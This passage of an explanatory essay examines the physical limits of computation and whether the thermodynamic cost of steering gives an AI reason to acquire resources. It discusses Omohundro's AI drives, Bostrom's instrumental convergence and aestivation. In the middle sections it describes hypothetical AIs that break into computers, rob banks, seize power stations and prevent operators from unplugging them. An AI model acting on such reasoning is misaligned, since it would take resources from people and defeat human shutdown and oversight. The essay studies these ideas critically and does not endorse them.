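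The saving has limits. Ten chips cost more than one, and transistors leak current as long as they are switched on, so running them too slowly wastes more energy than it saves. Earley co-founded Vaire Computing to develop a commercial reversible chip, and Michael Frank, an engineer who had worked on the MIT prototypes, joined the effort. In May 2025, Quanta Magazine still described practical reversible processors as something researchers hoped to see.

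### How close is the brain to its limits?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Estimates of how much it computes range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, depending on which events in the brain count as operations, so Sharma's figures imply between 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. This is more efficient than NVIDIA's peak figure for 4-bit numbers, but still 70,000 to 7 million times the Landauer bound for one bit. Yudkowsky had similarly claimed that the brain was about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows.

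Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and computer hardware, disagreed. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of its energy limit for its size. The argument has three parts:

- A reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, more than 50 times the Landauer bound, because a weaker signal would too often flip by accident.
- A wire passes a bit along in steps of about a nanometer, and each step takes a similar amount of energy. This comes to 10 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit for each millimeter, which matches real chips. For all the wiring in the brain, it gives 0.1 to 1 watt.
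- A synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, does something like an analog multiplication. Doing this with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt.

Cannell compares these figures with a brain that uses about 10 watts. A main reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes all three parts. A reliable bit does need a strong signal, but a machine can recover most of the signal's energy, so only about kT ln 2 has to become heat. This agrees with the earlier figures for slow erasure, where near-perfect reliability added very little. Multiplication can also be digital, and the minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its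 data any distance without using any.

Cannell replied that the limit was meant only for conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each signal, and agreed that the wording should have made this clearer. Mamaluy and colleagues use a similar limit for conventional logic (100kT, or about 2.6 electronvolts), so the first part of the argument is reasonable if it applies only to conventional computers.

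The claim about wires fared worse. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a prize contest for technical arguments on the question. Ege Erdil suggested checking the claim against a long cable, and another entrant did the calculation for 100 meters of commercial coaxial cable. A one-watt signal loses 0.9 watts, and the cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure. Steven Byrnes explained that the model fails because a short wire on a chip doesn't copy the bit from one nanometer to the next. When the voltage at one end rises, it rises along the whole wire almost at once. The organizer, who had given a talk in support of Cannell's view, became much more skeptical of it.

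The cable example shows that the energy used by short wires comes from engineering constraints, such as how thin the wires have to be, rather than from thermodynamics. The critics are therefore right about the physical limit. But the cable is far too thick to use inside a chip or a brain, so the example doesn't show that anyone could build a much more efficient brain. How close the brain comes to the best practical machine is still an open question.

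The dispute was heated because both sides connected it to how fast AI might improve. Cannell was arguing against Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI slightly smarter than people rapidly redesigns itself and becomes vastly more capable. Cannell reasoned that if the brain is near the practical limit, hardware that matches it will have little room left for improvement, and progress beyond human level will be slower. Cannell also expected such an AI to resemble the brain, since brain-like designs would be the only efficient ones.

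The critics replied that an AI could become much more capable without more efficient hardware, by improving its algorithms or running on more chips, and that it might also develop optical connections or reversible computers. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* also doubted that rapid improvement requires better hardware. Cannell answered that building more chips takes time and money, and that the success of simply scaling up neural networks suggests there is limited room for better algorithms.

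The objection about running more chips seems the strongest, because a limit on energy per operation doesn't limit the number of operations. An AI that needed a thousand times the power of a human brain would use 20 kilowatts, and a 100-megawatt data center could run 5,000 of them.

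## Does the cost give an AI a reason to acquire resources?

If an AI can do more by using more energy, the physical cost of steering might give it a reason to go and get that energy. Written out as an argument, the claim has five steps:

1. An AI with a goal in the physical world is steering, because it brings many possible states to a few.
2. Narrowing the possible states takes free energy or information.
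3. An AI that steers therefore needs a supply of one or the other.
4. It therefore has a reason to secure that supply.
5. It therefore tends to acquire more than it already holds.

The best-known predictions that AI systems will acquire resources are based on an AI's goals, not on the thermodynamic or informational cost of steering. Physics mainly determines which resources are useful to the AI.

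### Predictions of resource acquisition

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems that can improve themselves would develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

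Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks, so it has a reason to do both. It also has a reason to act quickly, because it could then use the resources for longer and because others might otherwise take them first. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, since having more of them helps with almost any goal.

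The argument depends on the AI behaving roughly like a maximizer of expected utility. Omohundro argues that agents that don't behave this way waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up time and energy. A self-improving AI would look for such flaws in itself and remove them if that didn't take too much effort. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, adds that military and economic pressures will lead designers to build approximately rational systems anyway.

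The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can do something that helps with many goals, such as filing a tax return, without having an urge to do it.

Bostrom argues that an AI with mature technology could turn free energy and matter into almost anything, including faster computers, backup systems and defenses. Such projects could easily use more than one planet's resources. Getting more would also take far less effort once the AI could build a self-replicating space probe, because a single successful launch could eventually settle much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet would then have a reason to expand,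 since it could use the extra resources to protect the planet and calculate better ways to run it. Caring less about the distant future wouldn't stop the expansion, because the AI would discount the effort of sending a probe in 100 million years by the same factor as the benefit.

Bostrom limits the claim by noting that acquiring resources may often not be worth the investment for an AI that lacks the technology to do it efficiently. He adds that when agents of similar power compete, the strategic considerations are too complicated for confident predictions, and a latecomer may find no resources left.

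Hanson came closer to the physical argument in 1992. He expected that regularly obtaining "entropic food", such as blank tape, would be a common subgoal for robots. This is a smaller claim than Bostrom's, because an agent that only has to offset its losses needs only as much as it loses.

### Does steering require a supply?

The cost doesn't always give an AI a reason to acquire resources, because some targets can be reached or maintained without a supply of free energy. For example, water left outdoors on a winter's night freezes, and a finished steel frame stays up. Steering needs a supply when the target has more free energy than the starting state, or when disturbances keep pushing the system out of the target and nothing holds it there.

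The AI's own computing is a better reason to expect a continuing need for resources. *Extending Landauer's Bound from Bit Erasure to Arbitrary Computation* (2015) relates the free energy reaching an organism or robot to the maximum computation it can do per unit of time. The paper also proves that a general-purpose computer needs extra thermodynamic work to serve several environments, even when its design accounts for how likely each one is.

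Suppose, for example, that a device erases bits and works equally often in two environments. In one, 90% of the bits are zeros, and in the other, 90% are ones. The best single design treats each bit as 50–50 and uses 0.69kT to erase it, whereas a design tailored to either environment would use 0.33kT. Not knowing its surroundings therefore raises an agent's minimum energy use, but in this example only by about a third of kT per bit.

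Current AI chips use around 10⁻¹² joules per operation, so an AI running on them needs power whatever its target is. Nearly all of that need is due to the hardware.

### Needing a supply and seeking one

A thermostat connected to an electric heater brings a house from many starting temperatures into a narrow range, and returns it to that range after somebody opens a window. Suppose the house is at 20 °C, the air outside is at 0 °C, and the walls lose 2,000 watts of heat. Even an ideal heat pump would need 2,000 × 20/293 ≈ 137 watts to replace this heat, and an ordinary electric heater needs the full 2,000 watts.

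A thermostat steers a house toward a set temperature, and doing so all winter requires a thermodynamic minimum of energy. If the mains supply fails, the house gets cold and the thermostat does nothing to restore the power, because it responds only to temperature. The argument that a system will try to acquire the energy it needs therefore fails for simple machines, which can need a supply without having any tendency to secure it.

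Flint's *The ground of optimization* can assume an external power source only because using power and obtaining it are separate jobs. A thermostat, for example, can use electricity that a power company supplies.

Flint also measures a system's robustness by the disturbances it can recover from, which can include power cuts. A hospital's heating recovers from a power cut because a generator starts automatically and runs until its fuel is gone. The second law applies equally to the house and the hospital. They behave differently because the hospital's engineers designed for power cuts.

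A system can seek resources without having a mind. Flint observes that no machine gathers and uses resources as flexibly as a tree. A tree grows towards light and water because natural selection favored ancestors that did so. But the physics of moving sugars up and down the trunk limits its height.

Planning could also lead an AI to secure its electricity supply. *Instrumental convergence* describes an instrumental strategy as one that an agent selects because it expects the strategy to achieve a goal. If an AI chooses actions by their predicted results, and predicts that its goal will fail without electricity, it has a reason to protect its supply. Whether an AI works like this depends on its design and training, so it can't be inferred from the thermodynamic need for power alone.

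Even a planning AI might do best by leaving its power supply alone. An AI in a data center gets power because people value its work, and interfering with the grid could end that arrangement. Bostrom makes a similar point about intelligence, arguing that an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much of its own. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. This changes if the AI expects its operators to cut the power. Omohundro's chess robot can't win games after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that.

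### Are these tendencies physical regularities?

Recent posts on AI safety forums argue that goals matter less in resource acquisition than Omohundro and Bostrom thought. One post compares AI systems with hurricanes and with Bénard cells, the regular patterns of circulation that form in a liquid heated from below. Hurricanes and Bénard cells last only while energy flows through them. The post argues that structures which obtain and use energy more effectively are more likely to persist, and concludes that acquiring resources is a physical consequence of persisting, with or without a goal.

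Selection explains why surviving things are often good at obtaining energy, but it needs a varied population in which some members die out and others spread. A single Bénard cell disappears when the heating stops and has no way to restart it. Some things, such as crystals, persist without a flow of energy. Developers who kept and copied the AI systems that secured the most computing power, and discarded the others, might still end up with acquisitive systems without intending to. The cause would be the developers' selection, which would operate even if the thermodynamic minimum were zero.

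Another post argues more carefully that persistence alone doesn't imply that a system will plan to obtain more resources or resist human control. Any system that maintains itself has to take in resources and get rid of waste, but this is as true of bacteria as of an AI. The argument seems right, and it is consistent with the thermostat example.

### How much would be enough?

If an AI plans to secure its supply, whether it then acquires more than it holds depends partly on how much its task can use. For example, suppose its only aim is to keep one bit at 0 while thermal noise flips the bit at random. For a small error rate ε, this takes at least about kT ln(1/ε) of energy per mean flip time.

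| Chance that the bit is wrong | Minimum per flip time | Joules at 300 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6.9kT | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| One in a million | 13.8kT | 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| One in a trillion | 27.6kT | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| One in a trillion trillion | 55.3kT | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Cutting the failure probability from one in a million to one in a trillion doubles the minimum energy, but only to about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If the bit flips once a second on average, holding it at the lower error rate for ten billion years takes at least 0.04 joules. Holding a terabyte of such bits takes about a microwatt.

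An AI with other uses for its energy would stop improving the odds at some point. Suppose that having the bit wrong for one flip time is as bad as losing L joules. The AI's total loss per flip time is then

εL + kT ln(1/ε)

which is lowest when ε = kT/L. The energy worth spending is therefore kT ln(L/kT). If L is one joule, this comes to 47kT. If L is 6 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly the energy that humanity uses in a year, it comes to 95kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Making failure 600 billion billion times worse only doubles the energy that the AI should spend to avoid it.

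Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips and that has no better use for its resources. Once it has made them, it uses extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check is worth far less than the one before but is still worth something, so the AI keeps acquiring resources as long as doing so has no downside that matters to it. The AI with the bit is in the same position, because a one in a trillion trillion chance of error is still better than one in a trillion.

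However, the condition that acquisition has no relevant cost is hard to meet. An AI whose bit is already right with a probability of 1 − 10⁻¹² can raise that probability by at most one part in a trillion. If its plan to take over a power station had a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving the bit permanently wrong, the plan would lower the probability overall. Bostrom's example allows for this, since the AI continues only while no other action has a higher expected utility. The second law requires so little extra energy in this example that other costs and risks would determine whether acquiring resources is worthwhile.

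### Why might an AI want far more than the minimum?

The calculation assumes that the AI can hold the bit at the thermodynamic minimum and that thermal noise is the only threat to it. Neither assumption is realistic, and dropping them can change how fast the need for resources grows as well as how large it is.

A controller could check the bit at regular intervals and reset it if it is wrong. A flip would then remain uncorrected for half an interval on average. To keep the bit wrong for only a millionth of the time, the controller would have to check it 500,000 times per mean flip time. For a trillionth, it would need 500 billion checks. If each check takes 10⁻¹² joules, the energy per flip time rises from half a microjoule to half a joule. This is a millionfold increase for an improvement that only doubles the minimum energy.

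With better engineering, reducing the chance of error from one in a million to one in a trillion can again take only about twice the energy. Suppose the AI stores several copies of the bit, checks them 100 times per mean flip time, resets any that are wrong, and reads the value by majority vote. Each copy then has at most about a 1% chance of being wrong at any moment. Seven copies keep the chance of a wrong majority below one in a million, and fifteen keep it below one in a trillion. At 10⁻¹² joules per copy checked, the energy rises from 0.7 to 1.5 nanojoules per flip time. This is still about ten billion times the minimum, but if the mean flip time is one second, a coin-cell battery holds enough energy for tens of thousands of years.

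Repairing damage from an AI's surroundings can take much more energy. The probability of a thermal disturbance falls exponentially with its size, but the probability of a storm, accident or attack need not fall as fast. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a disturbance that takes more than a megajoule to repair, and that the chance halves whenever the energy doubles. To have enough energy in reserve for all but one year in a million, the AI needs 10¹⁰ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in ten seconds. For all but one year in a trillion, it needs 10¹⁶ joules, which the same station produces in about four months. These figures are invented, but earthquake energies follow a pattern of this kind.

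This is probably the best reason for an AI with a modest goal to want large reserves. It also fits Bostrom's examples of backup systems and defenses. If the danger comes from an opponent, even a large reserve may not be enough, because the opponent can prepare a larger attack in response.

Extra computing could keep improving the AI's chances too. The slides of *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014) give a formula for the fully rational action at each moment. Evaluating it takes on the order of N Sᴺ Aᴺ steps, where N is how many moments ahead the agent looks, S the number of possible sensory inputs and A the number of possible actions. With ten inputs and ten actions, each extra moment multiplies the computing by more than 100. No real system could do this for long, so every AI has to approximate, and more computing could allow a better approximation. The difficulty comes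 from the time and memory required rather than from thermodynamics, since Bennett's reversible method could in principle do the calculation with hardly any dissipation.

An AI's goal can also make its need for resources unlimited. Omohundro's slides list "greedy" goals, such as controlling all matter and free energy, separately from the drives that other goals produce. An AI with a greedy goal would acquire free energy even if steering used none.

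If the Landauer bound were zero, Omohundro's chess robot would still need real computers and benefit from more of them, and an AI facing storms or rivals would still need reserves. If the bound were a million times higher, it would be 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit, and a chip could still erase 16 bits in an operation that used 10⁻¹² joules. The thermostat would still not try to secure its power. In all these cases, the behavior depends on the hardware, the goal or the surroundings, and hardly at all on the size of the bound.

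### The same premises predict thrift

Omohundro predicted that AIs would seek efficiency as well as resources. In the 2007 paper, the efficiency drive leads an AI to improve its algorithms, compress its data, build structures with atomic precision and replace physical things with virtual ones. It also leads the AI to compute reversibly and act adiabatically, which means gradually enough to waste very little energy. The 2013 account describes such a system as trying to make every joule and every atom count. An efficiency improvement has to be discovered and installed only once, but its benefit lasts as long as the system does.

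Using resources efficiently is as useful for different goals as acquiring more of them. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge machine strung with superconducting cables, which carry current without resistance. Someone who found it could guess, without knowing its purpose, that technologically advanced aliens had built it, because such a machine would serve so many goals. People have also responded to the energy demands of AI by looking for efficiency. According to Quanta Magazine, Michael Frank was interested in AI as a student in the 1990s, but turned to the physical limits of computing after realizing how much energy AI would use.

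An agent that wants more influence over its environment can try to get more energy or make better use of what it has. Omohundro's resource balance principle suggests that a rational system would shift resources towards whichever activity adds more expected utility at the margin, until every activity adds the same amount.

Computing hardware could currently be made much more efficient. A 100-megawatt data center that became ten times as efficient would gain as much computing as it would from another 900 megawatts of power, without taking that power from anyone. Chips use millions of times the Landauer bound, so thermodynamics allows improvements of this size. If hardware ever came close to its minimum, an AI that needed more irreversible computing could get it only by obtaining more energy. The physical minimum would then matter much more to the case for acquiring resources than it does now.

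However, using energy more efficiently doesn't always lead an AI to acquire less of it. An AI with a fixed task needs less energy as it becomes more efficient, but one that always benefits from more computing gains more from each joule. It can therefore have reason to work harder to obtain more energy.

Saving energy can also require more of another resource. An AI that saved energy by running reversible chips at a tenth of their usual speed would have less reason to acquire power stations, but it would need ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time.

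## For which goals would the physical minimum become the main constraint?

Keeping one bit at 0 takes so little energy that thermodynamics would hardly ever limit an AI with that goal. Other goals can have a far larger minimum energy requirement, and for some the total has no upper limit.

| Goal | How the minimum grows | What limits the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one arrangement, once | With the bits of entropy to remove | The arrangement itself |
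| Hold a state for a set time | With the time, or with its logarithm if a barrier can hold the state | The end date |
| Hold a state forever | Without limit, if the state needs repairs | Free energy, and how long matter lasts |
| Make as many copies as possible | With the number of copies | Usually matter |
| Compute as much as possible | With the number of bits erased | Free energy, and somewhere to put the entropy |

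### Goals with a finite total

Even a very exact arrangement has a modest minimum energy requirement. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If putting each atom in its place removes 10 bits of entropy, arranging the whole kilogram at room temperature takes at least 1.4 million joules, or 0.4 kilowatt-hours. The minimum can be lower still if the matter starts in a known state, because writing a pattern into it then removes no entropy from it, as Gurses (2026) notes in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*.

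Holding a state until a set date also has a finite physical minimum. An energy barrier is sometimes enough to hold it, and Gurses calculates that a barrier of 71kT keeps an atomic-scale structure in place for about 15 billion years, slightly longer than the age of the universe. When a controller has to make corrections instead, the minimum grows only until the set date.

### Holding a state forever

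No finite barrier lasts forever, so a permanent state needs repairs. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) points to a way to make something last indefinitely by adding backup copies very slowly. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing in any century, independently of the others, and failed copies are replaced from surviving ones. A civilization keeps two copies for the first ten centuries, three until the hundredth, four until the thousandth, and so on. It has only ten copies after a billion centuries, but the chance that all its copies ever fail in the same century is about 0.1%.

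The replacements never stop, however, so the total energy grows without limit. For a terabyte of data at room temperature, the minimum is a few billionths of a joule per century. The Earth's mass, converted into energy, could supply this for more than 10⁵⁰ years. Matter might not last that long, since protons may decay, though not for at least 10³⁴ years. A finite energy supply rules out endless repairs, but something else would probably fail first.

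### As many copies as possible

An AI that wants as many copies of something as possible can always use more matter. The speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe limit how much it can reach. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a large galaxy supercluster contains about 4 × 10⁴² kilograms of planets and other condensed matter. Probes traveling at 50% of the speed of light could reach 7 × 10⁴⁵ kilograms, and probes traveling at 99% could reach 3 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms.

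Suppose each copy weighs a kilogram and has the same minimum as the carbon above. Turning all the supercluster's condensed matter into copies would take at least 6 × 10⁴⁸ joules, the mass-energy of about 30 suns. The supercluster contains more than a quadrillion suns' worth of stars. If the AI used only the thermodynamic minimum, it would therefore run out of suitable matter long before it ran out of energy.

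### How much could the Earth compute?

Computation is different because it can keep using energy after all the available matter is in place. Reversible operations have no minimum energy requirement, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that even a reversible computer makes errors, and correcting them eventually requires erasing bits. The number of bits an AI can erase therefore limits how much it can compute in the long run.

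The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter on average, according to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. If all of it went into erasing bits at 300 kelvin, the ceiling would be

1.2 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 4 × 10³⁷ bits per second.

By Gurses's figures, a logic gate in a present-day chip uses about 230,000 times the Landauer bound each time it switches, and data centers used 55 gigawatts on average in 2025. Even if all that power went into switching gates, with one bit erased each time, the number of bits erased would have to double about 39 times to reach the ceiling. Until then, hardware and power supply would limit an AI on Earth more than the Landauer bound would, but steady exponential growth would eventually reach the ceiling.

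More energy from elsewhere would raise the limit, but the Earth would have to radiate away the added heat. It already radiates away the energy it absorbs from sunlight, at an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin. Computers that run on this sunlight add no further heat, as long as their solar panels don't make the planet reflect less light. Fusion plants, or satellites that beam power down, would add heat.

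Gurses calculates how hot a radiator with the Earth's area would get. An extra 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times humanity's present energy use, would raise its temperature by 5 degrees, to 260 kelvin. An extra 10¹⁹ watts would raise it to 769 kelvin, hot enough to melt lead.

A hotter radiator also raises the energy needed to erase each bit. Thermal radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so once a computer produces much more heat than it absorbs from its surroundings, using 16 times the power doubles its temperature. Each joule then erases half as many bits, so the computer erases bits only 8 times as fast. An AI with a fixed store of energy can therefore erase more bits in total by working slowly, but one with a deadline has a reason to run hot.

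### Why does cold help?

A joule of heat adds more entropy to cold surroundings than to warm ones, so the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is lower in cold surroundings. At 10 kelvin, it is 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, a thirtieth of the minimum at 300 kelvin. But if a refrigerator pumps the heat from a cold computer into a room at 300 kelvin, the minimum for the whole process is the same as for a computer at 300 kelvin.

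The computer therefore has to be somewhere cold. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, argues that advanced civilizations might do their computing in the outer regions of planetary systems. An object at 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun settles at about 12 kelvin. Erasing a bit there takes 1/25 of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin, but a flat radiator needs about 400,000 times the area to release the same power.

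Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, analyzes structures that surround a star and capture its light. When building material is scarce, they work best close to the star, where they run hot. Doubling the computing by making a complete shell larger and colder would take 16 times the material. Garrett accepts this calculation but expects energy to be scarcer than material for a long-lived civilization, in which case the same Landauer bound would favor the larger, colder design. Garrett adds that nobody can settle in advance which limit a real civilization would face.

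### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilization could also wait for its surroundings to cool. The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, is now at 2.7 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that its temperature will fall for about 1.4 trillion years, until it drops below 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the temperature physicists assign to the horizon of an accelerating universe. A joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today.

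The aestivation hypothesis is that a civilization wanting as much computation as possible would gather resources, use very little energy, and wait. It is named after the sleep of some animals through hot summers, and could explain why we see no aliens. The claimed gain is so large that the Earth's mass, used as fuel at the end, would allow more computation than the observable universe if it were burned now. Stars would waste little in the meantime, because a typical star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime.

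The full gain is out of reach in practice. A civilization the size of a supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the entropy of a single bit at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Sandberg and colleagues describe a more realistic case at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, where a joule could still erase about 300 million times as many bits as it can now.

Very large black holes are already much colder than the cosmic background. One with the mass of a billion suns has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, so a civilization that could put its waste heat into such a black hole would have less reason to wait for the universe to cool.

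### Does early computing waste the later gain?

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilization has no need to stay inactive. They reason that erasing data uses up negentropy rather than energy. A system's negentropy is the difference between the entropy it has and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of data at any temperature.

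The original argument gives a different answer because it assumes that all the entropy goes into the cosmic background. In that case, the background's temperature sets the minimum work, and waiting helps. But stars, planets and gas clouds can also absorb entropy, and they differ in temperature.

For example, the metal bar from an earlier section has one half at 290 kelvin and the other at 310. An engine running between the halves can drive an eraser that moves entropy from a memory into the colder half. By the time both halves reach 300 kelvin, the eraser has cleared about 10²² bits. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so waiting for a colder sky would gain nothing.

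Once the bar is at a single temperature, further erasures need something colder, such as the sky. If the bar has a constant heat capacity C and starts at temperature T_R, Bennett and colleagues show that it can erase at most

N = (C/k ln 2) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)] bits

before it cools to the sky's temperature T. With the sky at 3 kelvin, this comes to 2 × 10²⁷ bits. With the sky at 0.03 kelvin, it comes to 2 × 10²⁹. A civilization that used the bar at 3 kelvin and then let it cool along with the sky would gain almost nothing more, because there would never again be a large temperature difference to use. At this stage waiting does pay, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed.

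Using the bar's internal difference first would reduce the later total by only about one part in 20 million. By the same formula, each bit of entropy that the bar absorbs early reduces the number of bits it can erase later by exactly one.

Bennett and colleagues also describe a way to postpone the waiting stage. A civilization could trap some of today's background radiation in an insulated container and put entropy there instead of into the open sky. It would keep control of that entropy, so it could still use the container's heat when the sky is colder. It could repeat this until it had no more matter for containers. It would have to choose between erasing now and erasing later only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and that matter had settled to a common temperature.

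This seems a good answer to the claim that a civilization should stay inactive, but a colder sky would still offer a gain in the final stage. Even that gain is uncertain. Bennett and colleagues note that perfect insulation may be impossible, that heat exchange with an ever thinner background would become very slow, and that the advantage of waiting might disappear in a more realistic model of the universe.

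### When should a civilization gather resources?

Both papers favor gathering resources early if the goal is unlimited computation, although they disagree about when to use them. Sandberg and colleagues favor this because the universe's expansion will carry most matter out of reach and rivals might take the rest. Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling background gives a civilization another reason to take control of matter, even inert matter at a uniform temperature, because it can use that matter to contain entropy.

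These conclusions depend on assumptions that don't come from thermodynamics. A civilization that needs an answer this century gains nothing from a universe that will be colder in a trillion years. One that faces rivals may have to stay active to watch for attacks and respond to them, as Hanson argues in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*. If computation has value only when the whole civilization can share the results, matter far beyond the home supercluster is worth much less, since cosmic expansion will eventually cut off contact with it.

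Whether the physical minimum becomes the main constraint depends mostly on the size of the goal. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that a civilization with limited aims could stay home and wait, because its own planet would eventually provide all the computation it wanted. The only risk they see is that a more expansive civilization might arrive first.
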